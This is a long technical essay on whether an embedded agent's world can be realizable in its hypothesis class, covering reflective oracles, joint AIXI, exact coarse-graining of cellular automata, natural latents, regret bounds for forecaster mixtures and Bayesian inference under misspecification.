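Letting the oracle randomize prevents contradictions. Let $T$ be a program that queries the oracle about whether $T$'s own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. ($T$ can refer to itself by quining.) If the oracle returns yes with probability $a$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

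- If $a$ is above 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make $a$ zero.
- If $a$ is below 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make $a$ one.
- If $a$ is 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. If $T$ asked about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

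Suppose a program outputs 1 with a probability of 50%, outputs 0 with a probability of 10%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 50% to 90%. This turns every program into a proper probability distribution, so the class no longer includes the defective hypotheses that Solomonoff's construction had to allow.

To estimate the probability that $T$ outputs 1, an agent asks the oracle to compare it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty questions narrow the probability to a range about one millionth wide. The agent never runs $T$, so $T$'s running time doesn't matter. Irreflexivity is not an obstacle for an agent with such an oracle.

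### What the 2016 theorem proves

Leike and colleagues consider the class of environments that a program with a reflective oracle can generate, which includes every computable environment. They prove that this class contains a Bayesian average over its members and a best policy for an agent that uses that average.

The agent finds its best action by consulting the oracle. Suppose it has two actions, whose expected values $V_1$ and $V_2$ lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

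$$\frac{1 + V_1 - V_2}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are best.

An agent of this kind can give positive probability to a world that contains other agents exactly as powerful as itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a theory with reflective oracles can treat agents like any other part of the environment, but add that such models still have major limitations.

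No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, as with Solomonoff's predictor. At stage $k$, their program has a table of answers to the first $k$ questions. It checks that the table is consistent by running each program in those questions for $k$ steps, and it backtracks if it can't extend the table consistently. The first ten questions have about $10^{30}$ possible tables, though the search doesn't have to try them all.

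In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, correct the 2016 paper's result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game and play it repeatedly. The 2016 paper did not state or prove this result fully correctly. The new proof shows that Bayesian players with reflective oracles end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

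This seems to conflict with earlier impossibility results. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. In the equilibrium of a single round, both choose at random with even odds. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that rational players would almost never do this. A rational player randomizes only if both choices have exactly equal value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also fill in outputs for programs that never finish so that the two values are exactly equal.

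If the players don't know the game, they can act badly even with a grain of truth. In an example from the 2016 paper, the player who wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first could win every round by always showing heads, or the second could by repeating tails, tails, heads. But under each player's prior, any departure from its routine very probably leads to zero reward forever. So neither departs, and neither finds out that this is false.

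Thompson sampling avoids this trap. An agent using it draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches one. However, Meulemans and colleagues warn that this exploration may permanently disable the agent.

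### Joint AIXI and the copying world

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given, but an embedded agent's actions are events in the world like any others. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct remedy, an agent they call joint AIXI. It uses a single Solomonoff prior to predict the whole record of alternating actions and percepts, where each percept is an observation and a reward.

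The negative result concerns a very simple world, in which each percept is a copy of the action just before it. Even in this world, for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the next percept matching the action never settles near 1.

The problem arises because these sequences are all uncomputable. Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the class may contain no hypothesis that generates the whole record of actions and percepts, even though a trivial rule generates every percept. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about which actions the agent would take, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

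The positive result needs only a small change to the predictor. The Solomonoff prior's probabilities for the next symbol sum to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If the predictor rescales them to sum to one at each step, its probability for the correct percept approaches one in every deterministic environment that a program can generate. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions.

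Together, the two results imply that the original predictor fails in the copying world because it assigns the missing probability to the record ending. Rescaling is enough to fix its predictions, so it can't have kept predicting mismatches.

Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem. The negative result may be harmless in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose the adversary's actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles a neat solution, since the agent's actions then come from a process inside its own hypothesis class.

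### Agents that predict themselves and each other

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with oracles. Each hypothesis in their theory is a program that represents a whole universe. The program outputs the agent's actions and percepts as one sequence and can query an oracle. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, as Solomonoff's does.

One version uses reflective oracles, and another uses a new oracle that answers questions only about the agent's overall prediction, $\rho$, such as whether $\rho$ gives the next bit more than a 60% chance of being 1. Because $\rho$ is a weighted average over all the programs that may consult this oracle, the definition is circular, so the paper also proves that a consistent solution exists.

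With this oracle, programs that never finish contribute nothing to the prediction, whereas a reflective oracle fills in their output arbitrarily. But before a program asks the oracle its first question, it must set a limit on the number of questions for each output bit. The agents can therefore only approximate the best plan over a limited number of future steps. They must also all have the same prior, while agents with a reflective oracle may have different ones.

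Both versions contain their own agents, so the merging-of-opinions theorem applies. As the agents interact, their predictions of themselves and of each other converge to the true probabilities. No agent has to simulate another agent simulating it, because the oracle's answers are consistent with how all the agents use them.

Accurate prediction still doesn't guarantee good choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead can fail to reach its best policy, even when its hypothesis class contains the truth. The proof uses a particular environment and a particular universal machine.

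The prior also makes an agent expect others to resemble it. Suppose two agents each run on a routine of 1,000 bits. A program for their universe must include both routines if they are unrelated, but only one copy if they are the same. That saves about 1,000 bits and multiplies the prior weight by about $2^{1000}$. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can then treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, whereas standard game theory recommends defection.

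### A shared oracle and unlimited computation

These guarantees of mutual prediction require all the agents to use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each ask an oracle which side of the road the other will take, and then take that side. One reflective oracle could consistently answer "left" for both drivers, and another could answer "right" for both. If the drivers consult different oracles, one takes the left and the other takes the right, so both predictions are wrong.

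Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and hope that later work can do without it. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for separate players. It makes more sense for one agent that uses the same oracle to predict itself and its surroundings. They expect such an agent to learn even in a world without oracles, as long as that world is in its class, which includes every computable world.

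If our universe is computable, it is realizable for an agent with a reflective oracle, but no such agent could exist in our universe.

On AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent can't have a perfect model of itself. One was that a person who hears a prediction of their action may do the opposite. Reflective oracles solve this problem, at least when the predictions are probabilities. For example, the program $T$ does the opposite of whatever the oracle answers, but a forecast of 50% is still exactly right.

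The other reason was irreflexivity. The agent is assumed to get a reflective oracle's answers without computing them, which doesn't reduce the computation that hypotheses require. Wyeth and Hutter call the unlimited computation a serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues accept that their agents are uncomputable and that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth.

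The limit-computable construction has the same problem. At stage $k$ it runs each program for only $k$ steps, and the search takes longer than that, so the construction cuts off any hypothesis that reproduces the search step by step. A hypothesis could instead look up the results in a table, but something would have to compute the table beforehand.

Defenders can reply that an idealized agent may still be a useful guide for building a limited one. Wyeth and Hutter value the construction because it gives an algorithm that can stop at any time with a provisional answer, which nobody has shown to be possible for AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues compare their predictor to a neural network trained on records of agents interacting. Because training has in effect computed the table in advance, the network can predict the next action or observation directly, without working through an endless series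 of agents modelling each other.

This is a reasonable way to design a predictor, but it doesn't make the world realizable for the network. The convergence theorems assume exact Bayesian updating and a hypothesis class that contains the truth, and a trained network has neither. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether performance declines gradually or collapses when both assumptions hold only approximately.

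## Whether coarse-grained models are enough

People predict many things without simulating atoms. Cooks think about temperature, astronomers about planets and traders about prices. Each of these coarse variables summarizes an enormous number of particles, and some seem to follow laws that take very little computation to apply. A defender of simple laws can therefore propose that an agent leave atoms out of its hypotheses. If a law about coarse variables is exactly true and the agent has enough computing power to apply it, the part of the world that the law covers could be realizable even if the whole world is not.

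### When a coarse law is exact

Let $x$ be a complete, fine-grained state of some system, and let $c(x)$ be the coarse state that summarizes it. The coarse states have an exact law of their own if, for every coarse state $k$,

$$\Pr(c(x_{t+1})=k \mid x_t=x)=\Pr(c(x_{t+1})=k \mid x_t=y)\quad\text{whenever } c(x)=c(y).$$

Two fine states that look the same at the coarse level must give the same probabilities for the next coarse state. Then someone who knows the current coarse state can't improve a coarse forecast by also learning the fine state.

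Suppose the weather has three states, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's:

| Today | Dry tomorrow | Drizzle tomorrow | Downpour tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Drizzle | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Downpour | 40% | 50% | 10% |

An agent that cares only about staying dry can group drizzle and downpour together as "wet". The grouping is exact because each has a 40% chance of being followed by a dry day. Under the coarse law, the chance of a dry day is 80% after a dry day and 40% after a wet one.

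If the last row is instead 10%, 60% and 30%, the chance of a dry tomorrow is still 40% after drizzle, but only 10% after a downpour. On the first wet day after a dry one, the odds are three to one that the rain is drizzle, so the chance of a dry tomorrow is $0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 32.5\%$. On the second wet day in a row, the odds are two to one and the chance is 30%. Knowing that today is wet is no longer enough to determine the chance of a dry tomorrow, because the length of the wet spell changes the odds that the rain is drizzle.

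The agent can still calculate exact odds for dry and wet days by keeping track of how likely drizzle and downpour are, but then it has to compute with the detail that the coarse-grained model was meant to leave out. This is easy with two kinds of rain but infeasible with 300 two-state particles, which have $2^{300}$ joint states.

Physical coarse variables seldom meet the condition exactly. Astronomers can predict the Earth's orbit very well by treating the planet as a single point. But a one-tonne probe that leaves at 10 kilometres per second pushes the Earth the other way, which moves the planet by about the radius of a hydrogen atom after a year. The orbit therefore depends very slightly on whether an engineer approved the launch. The effect is too small to matter in astronomy, but a hypothesis that ignores the launch is not exactly true. Adding a little noise to the law would make the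 hypothesis exactly true only if the noise had exactly the right distribution.

### Irreducible rules with predictable large-scale behaviour

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it. He conjectured that many systems in nature are irreducible, perhaps including the universe.

In *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018), Jonathan Gorard argues that at least some physical systems must be irreducible, meaning that no simulation of them runs faster than the systems themselves. Suppose that every system containing a computer had a faster simulation. Someone could then program the computer to run the faster simulation of its own system, read off its own predicted final state, and finish in a different one. The prediction would be wrong, so at least one such system has no faster simulation. The argument covers deterministic systems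 and doesn't identify which familiar ones, such as the weather, are irreducible. Gorard concludes that the hypothesis that the universe is computable, if true, is useful only for checking events after they have happened. The agent in the laboratory example is in the same position because it computes each digit a year late.

An irreducible system could still have a predictable coarse description. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions in a 2004 letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They studied the elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for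 each of the eight ways to colour these three cells, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld did roughly the following:

1. They grouped the cells into blocks of $N$ and computed what a block becomes after $N$ steps, for every possible content of the block and its two neighbours.
2. They chose a projection, which gives each possible block a coarse colour.
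3. They checked whether cases that look the same in coarse colours always have results that look the same. If not, they tried another projection or block size.

This is the weather condition without the probabilities. Because the check covers every case, a coarse rule that passes is exact for every starting row, however long the automaton runs. (They excluded projections that give every block the same colour, since these always pass and carry no information.)

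Rule 184, for example, is a simple model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and counted the cars in each pair. The three possible counts obey an exact rule of their own, which describes empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random and may be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Large black regions therefore shrink at a constant rate from both ends, and predicting this takes almost no computation. Replacing one block that is not all black with another such block can make a difference that spreads through the fine pattern without limit,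 but the coarse pattern stays the same.

However, the coarse rule leaves out nearly everything that happens. If we choose each starting cell's colour by coin flip, a block is still black after 15 steps of rule 146 only if 33 neighbouring cells all started black. The chance of that is about one in 8.6 billion, so an agent using the coarse rule would correctly predict white almost everywhere and miss all the complicated behaviour.

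Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all projections from one elementary rule to another for blocks of up to seven cells, where the earlier search had stopped at four. Their program abandons a projection as soon as it finds a violation. Checking every projection of seven-cell blocks in full would have taken about $10^{27}$ years. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for the 16 remaining rules, and nobody has shown whether those rules have any.

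A rule can be among the 240 without becoming much more predictable. Rule 110 can run any program and was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. Using blocks of six cells, they could reduce its 64 possible blocks to 63 coarse colours, which simplifies the rule only slightly. They also found a coarse description that is fully predictable but trivial. It tracks only where the pattern 01010 occurs, and Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the exact law is that the pattern never appears after the start.

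Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with a 14-colour automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate all other cellular automata. Albert and Culik left some of the rule unspecified, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting a cell keep its colour, they found a four-colour coarse description in which nothing ever changes. It correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the computation around them. An agent could therefore make exact predictions about some large-scale features of a world whose full behaviour no program can predict in general.

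Short laws may make coarse-grained descriptions easier to find. For blocks of four cells, the table of results has 4,096 entries of four bits each, yet a short program can compute it from the eight bits of the original rule. Tables this regular are much easier to simplify than random ones. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a projection onto two colours, compared with about one in 16 million random four-colour rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and the conjecture counts coarse-grainings with trivial laws, like the one for rule 110. But short rules were still linked to successful projections when they allowed only projections that split the possible states equally between two colours.

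The real world is also quantum mechanical. *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) looks for exact coarse-grainings of quantum automata and gets a very restrictive result for the simplest kind, which merges each pair of cells into one cell and every two time steps into one step. It suggests that these systems have too few options for what to erase, and that larger blocks might work better. *Renormalisation of Fermionic Cellular Automata* (2025) extends the exact condition to automata made of fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons.

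### Which summaries matter at a distance

An agent also has to choose its coarse variables, and it can't try every projection of the physical world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions for a summary that carries exactly the information one part of a system has about another. (Wentworth is the johnswentworth who wanted to know which questions an agent could answer with a compressed model of itself.)

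Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system, and let $\Lambda$ be a proposed summary. Wentworth and Lorell call $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it satisfies both of these conditions:

- **Mediation:** given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so learning the details of $X_1$ adds nothing to a prediction of $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

Their main example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring one fairly large chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and measuring any other such chunk would give almost the same estimate. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk, because chaotic motion has scrambled the details. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

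Each condition is easy to satisfy separately. A complete description of $X_1$ satisfies mediation, and a constant satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any summary satisfying mediation determines every summary satisfying redundancy. This holds because the mediating summary must contain all the information the two parts share. A natural latent is therefore the smallest summary that mediates between the parts, and any two natural latents for the same parts contain the same information.

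Exact natural latents require some function of $X_1$ to equal some function of $X_2$ with certainty, which is rare in practice. The approximate version allows small errors, measured in bits. If a summary $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and another summary $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then for two parts

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

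where $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is given.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. Let $\Lambda'$ be the side that comes up more often in the first batch. Unless the coin is almost fair, the second batch nearly always has the same majority, and on average, knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$.

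The two parts can also be the same system at different times. In some Markov chains, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same for a long time while the rest mixes thoroughly. The stable component is then approximately a natural latent between the initial and final states, so an agent making a long-range forecast can ignore everything else.

But useful natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell also ask when two agents can translate between their different concepts, not whether an agent's world is realizable, and they assume that both agents already make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. An agent can use their theorems to identify which summary suits a given probability distribution, but it still needs to get the distribution right.

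### When small details decide large outcomes

The chaos that makes temperature a good summary of a gas makes other coarse variables unpredictable. Take a number between 0 and 1, and at each step double it and drop the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. Let the coarse variable be whether the number is below a half, which depends only on its first digit. After 50 steps, this variable depends on the 51st digit of the starting number. Someone who measures the starting number to one part in a million knows about 20 binary digits and can forecast for about 20 steps.

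Whether the coarse law "even odds at every step" is true depends on details the agent can't see. The law is exactly true if the starting digits are independent and random, but false if a pseudorandom generator produced them. Even then, the agent may have no feasible way to find a better law.

Some coarse variables can still work in a chaotic system. Israeli and Goldenfeld consider a system that can settle into either of two regions and moves chaotically within each. A coarse model can record which region the system is in and ignore its path there, as long as the system stays in that region.

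Computers are a harder case, because engineers design them to turn tiny differences in voltage into large, visible effects. In the laboratory that keeps scrambling a published number, the digit on the screen is a very coarse variable, but predicting it still takes a year of computation. An agent can model the computer as a set of logic gates instead of simulating its electrons, which greatly reduces the computation needed for each step but not the number of steps. Gorard gives an example with only one bit of output, in which a computer aims a cannon that fires a particle at a wedge. The coarse variable is whether the particle bounces up or down, and the argument against a faster simulation applies to this bit too.

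Other agents cause the same problem. A price may depend on a trader who runs a program that the agent doesn't have the compute to run, and the trader may also be trying to predict the agent. On AXRP, Kosoy said that if other agents are predicting us, we cannot predict them, so none of our explicit hypotheses describes an environment that contains them. Agents with a shared reflective oracle could predict each other's probabilities, but physical agents don't have such an oracle.

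### The part that the model leaves out

Even an exact coarse law covers only some of what an agent observes. In Kosoy's example of a world where every second bit is zero, an agent could ignore the other bits. Its remaining observations would be realizable by a trivial hypothesis, and the usual theorems would apply to them.

This works only if the agent knows in advance what it can ignore. To compare a hypothesis about temperature with one about traffic by Bayes' rule, the agent needs both hypotheses to assign probabilities to the same observations. It must therefore extend each coarse law with a distribution over everything the law leaves out. That distribution is usually false, and the error can distort what the agent learns. The agent also needs such a distribution if its rewards depend on what the law leaves out.

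*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of how a false assumption about the remainder can cost money. Omega, a very good predictor, will ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob correctly believes that each answer is independently "yes" with probability 1/2. He can decline to bet, but if he bets, he wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. If he assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether he will be right, he expects to gain 5 cents by betting.

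But Omega can predict Bob's answers and knows the right ones. Bob would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His true expected result is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475,$$

a loss of 47.5 cents per bet. Bob's model of the questions is exactly right, and he loses because of the distribution he assigned to Omega's choice. He could instead adopt a hypothesis on which the correct answer depends on the one he gives, but this would be an odd view of cause and effect. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave Omega's choice open with a credal set and decline the bet.

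An agent could also keep many coarse models and switch between them. A commenter under MIRI's page on embedded world models suggests grouping people into families for one problem, organizations for another and ideologies for a third. None of these groupings is more fundamental than the others. But another commenter cites Paul Davis, who studied how to combine models for military use and warned that their components rely on "context-sensitive assumptions, some of which are tacit". A model of families may take employment as fixed, while a model of organizations takes family life as fixed, so joining the two doesn't automatically give a correct distribution over both.

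Abstraction makes part of the world realizable if the agent's hypothesis class includes the true distribution over its coarse observations and the agent has enough computing resources to compute it. The omitted details must affect those observations only in ways that this distribution already includes. If the agent also acts, the distribution must cover the effects of its actions, and the agent's rewards must depend only on the coarse variables. The merging-of-opinions theorem then applies to the coarse observations, but it guarantees nothing about the rest of the world.

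Kosoy accepts that the world has regularities that take little computation. She disagrees with the defender of simple laws about whether these regularities add up to one true probability distribution over everything an agent observes.

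## Predicting with approximately correct models

Engineers steer spacecraft using Newton's laws, although physicists have known for a century that those laws are not exactly true. A defender of simple laws can therefore argue that an agent only needs models that predict well, even if none of them is the true distribution. The mathematics largely supports this argument for an agent that observes the world without acting on it, but how much the agent gains depends on which models it can run.

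### A bound that holds for any data

We can treat each hypothesis as a forecaster instead of a possible world. A forecaster is any rule that gives probabilities for the next observation based on the earlier ones, and it can be useful without being true. Its score is its total surprise, or log loss.

For the Solomonoff prior $M$, the regret bound for Bayesian prediction is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{P(x)} + K(P) + c$$

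for every record $x$ and every computable forecaster $P$. Here $K(P)$ is the forecaster's description length, and the constant $c$ depends only on the universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, quote the same inequality without the logarithms. It contains no true distribution and no average over possible data, so it holds for each record separately, including records that no program could have generated. If a program could imitate a meteorologist, the log loss of $M$ would exceed the meteorologist's by at most the length of that program plus $c$, whatever the atmosphere is really doing.

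No program can compute $M$, but an agent can compute a mixture of $N$ forecasters it can run. If each has weight $1/N$, the mixture's total log loss is at most $\log_2 N$ bits more than that of the best forecaster.

If the agent that divides a million operations among a thousand hypotheses mixes them as forecasters with equal weights, it loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, however long it runs. For example, if the best forecaster of rain loses 0.6 bits a day over 10,000 days, it loses 6,000 bits in total, and the mixture loses at most 6,010, or 0.601 a day. The bound holds even if all thousand forecasters are false. It also doesn't require any of them to describe the agent, so irreflexivity does not affect it.

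The bound holds even against an opponent who reads each of the agent's forecasts and then outputs the bit the agent thought less likely. The agent loses at least one bit per step, so after $n$ steps the bound implies that every forecaster in the mixture has lost at least $n-10$ bits. Always answering 50% would lose $n$ bits, so the agent does no better than that, and its best forecaster does at most 10 bits better.

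In the laboratory that keeps scrambling a number, a mixture that includes a forecaster assigning each digit a 10% probability will predict about as well as that forecaster. The bound then compares the agent with this forecaster instead of the rule the agent cannot run.

A mixture also weighs a model's accuracy against the length of its description. For example, a refined model might take 900 more bits to describe than a crude one but save 0.01 bits per observation. With a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, the mixture gives the crude model more weight for the first 90,000 observations and the refined model more weight after that.

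However, an approximate model must give some probability to its own errors. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, its log loss is infinite and Bayes' rule eliminates it permanently, even after a million correct predictions. A forecaster that is right 999 times in 1,000 and gives its predictions 99.9% probability has an average log loss of only about 0.011 bits per observation.

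### What the best member of a class is worth

Doing nearly as well as the best forecaster is worth little if the best is poor. Laplace's rule is the forecast of a learner who thinks that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next flip a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

of being heads. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule settles on 50%. No fixed bias does better, but a child would soon predict every flip.

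Laplace's rule does worse if the outcomes come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The first seven flips include five heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of 6/9 just before eight tails in a row. After those, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65%, just before 16 heads. After the 16 heads, its probability for heads is back to two thirds, and 32 tails follow. The forecast never converges, and at the start of each long run it favours the wrong side by about two to one.

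The regret bound still holds. Over the first ten runs (1,023 flips), Laplace's rule loses about 944 bits, and the best fixed bias in hindsight loses 939. But a forecaster that gives 99% to a repeat of the last outcome loses only about 75. An equal mixture of this forecaster and Laplace's rule would lose at most one bit more than the forecaster alone, so a learner can greatly reduce its loss by using a better class of forecasters.

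Statisticians have also asked which hypotheses a Bayesian ends up believing when all of them are false. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is relative entropy,

$$D(P^*\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P^*(x)\log_2\frac{P^*(x)}{P(x)},$$

which is the average extra surprise per observation from using $P$ instead of the true distribution $P^*$.

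An example with two hypotheses shows why. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the learner considers only 50% and 80%. The relative entropies of the true distribution with respect to these hypotheses are 0.029 and 0.151 bits, so each flip shifts the odds towards 50% by an average of 0.122 bits. By the law of large numbers, the total shift grows roughly in proportion to the number of flips. After 1,000 flips it is about 122 bits, and the learner is practically certain of 50%.

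Berk's theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For infinite classes, it also needs technical conditions that make the averages converge uniformly over the hypotheses. If two hypotheses tie for closest to the true distribution, the theorem implies only that the learner's probability concentrates on the pair. For example, the learner with a fair coin and the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 switches between them forever.

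Cosma Shalizi extended the result in 2009 to data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones. His version uses the long-run relative entropy per observation. It requires each hypothesis's average surprise to settle to a limit, and the prior to give very little weight to hypotheses so complex that their averages settle too slowly. The usual reason to expect the averages to settle is ergodicity, which means roughly that every kind of event occurs in one long history as often as its probability implies.

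The doubling runs violate this assumption. The share of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so no bias is closest in the long run. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesians have some guarantees under ergodicity, but that guaranteeing anything for an arbitrary environment is very hard. An embedded agent has little reason to assume ergodicity for the whole world, where many important events happen only once.

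### A learner that misses the best model

A Bayesian can fail to find the closest model even when the data are independent and there is a single closest model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed this in simulations of an ordinary statistical task, fitting a curve to points.

In their simplest example, a fair coin flip decides how to generate each point. On heads, the horizontal coordinate $X$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and the vertical coordinate $Y$ is noise that averages zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The best curve for squared error is therefore the flat line $Y=0$. The learner considers polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise around the curve is equally large everywhere. Every model is false, because the noise vanishes at half the points. But the flat line is also the closest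 to the truth in relative entropy, and it belongs to the simplest model, which has substantial prior weight.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the learner moved to more complex models as the data increased. After 100 points, its average curve still had wiggles that fitted the noise, and it predicted badly. With a single model of high but finite dimension, the learner eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. The points at exactly zero caused the problem, although they lie on the best curve. Without those points, the standard method did very well.

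The learner's log loss did not get worse. A mixture of curves that agree at $X=0$ and spread out elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with $X$, which no single model in the class can do. The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best model, even though its average curve has a much higher squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayesian learning is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. They also note that the known theorems about when the posterior concentrates on the closest model need much stronger conditions than the theorems for correct models.

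Their repair is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

$$\text{new weight} \;\propto\; \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the learner never updates its beliefs. With $\eta=1/2$, it takes two observations to shift the odds as far as a single observation would under Bayes' rule.

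The right learning rate depends on the unknown truth, so the SafeBayes algorithm estimates it from the data. It tries a range of rates, going through the observations in order for each. Before each observation, it records the expected surprise of a single model drawn at random according to the current weights. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total. Scoring single models removes the advantage of averaging models that disagree, so a learner whose weight is spread over conflicting curves scores badly.

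In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. It did hardly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed on whether real data cause the same trouble.

### Regular even bits and unmodelled odd bits

An agent with an approximate model often has a good rule for one part of its observations and a poor one for the rest. Kosoy told Filan that the poorly modeled part can keep a Bayesian from learning the regular part. For example, if the prior doesn't capture how the odd-numbered bits of a sequence behave, the learner may fail to converge on the even-numbered bits, even if those follow a simple rule.

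Suppose every even bit is 0, every odd bit is 1, and a learner has two hypotheses. The first correctly predicts that every even bit is 0 but gives each odd bit only a 10% chance of being 1. The second treats all the bits as fair coin flips. The first gives each observed pair of even and odd bits a probability of 10%, and the second gives it 25%. After ten pairs, the odds in favour of the second have grown by a factor of about 9,500. The learner now assigns roughly equal probabilities to 0 and 1 for the next even bit, although every even bit so far has been 0.

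Adding a third hypothesis, with zeros for the even bits and fair coin flips for the odd ones, solves the problem because it gives each pair 50%. The Solomonoff prior includes every such recombination. For every computable forecaster, there is another that treats the odd bits the same way and gets the even bits right, with a slightly longer description. This makes it plausible that Solomonoff's predictor learns the even bits, but doesn't prove it, since the predictor's average over all programs might still be wrong occasionally.

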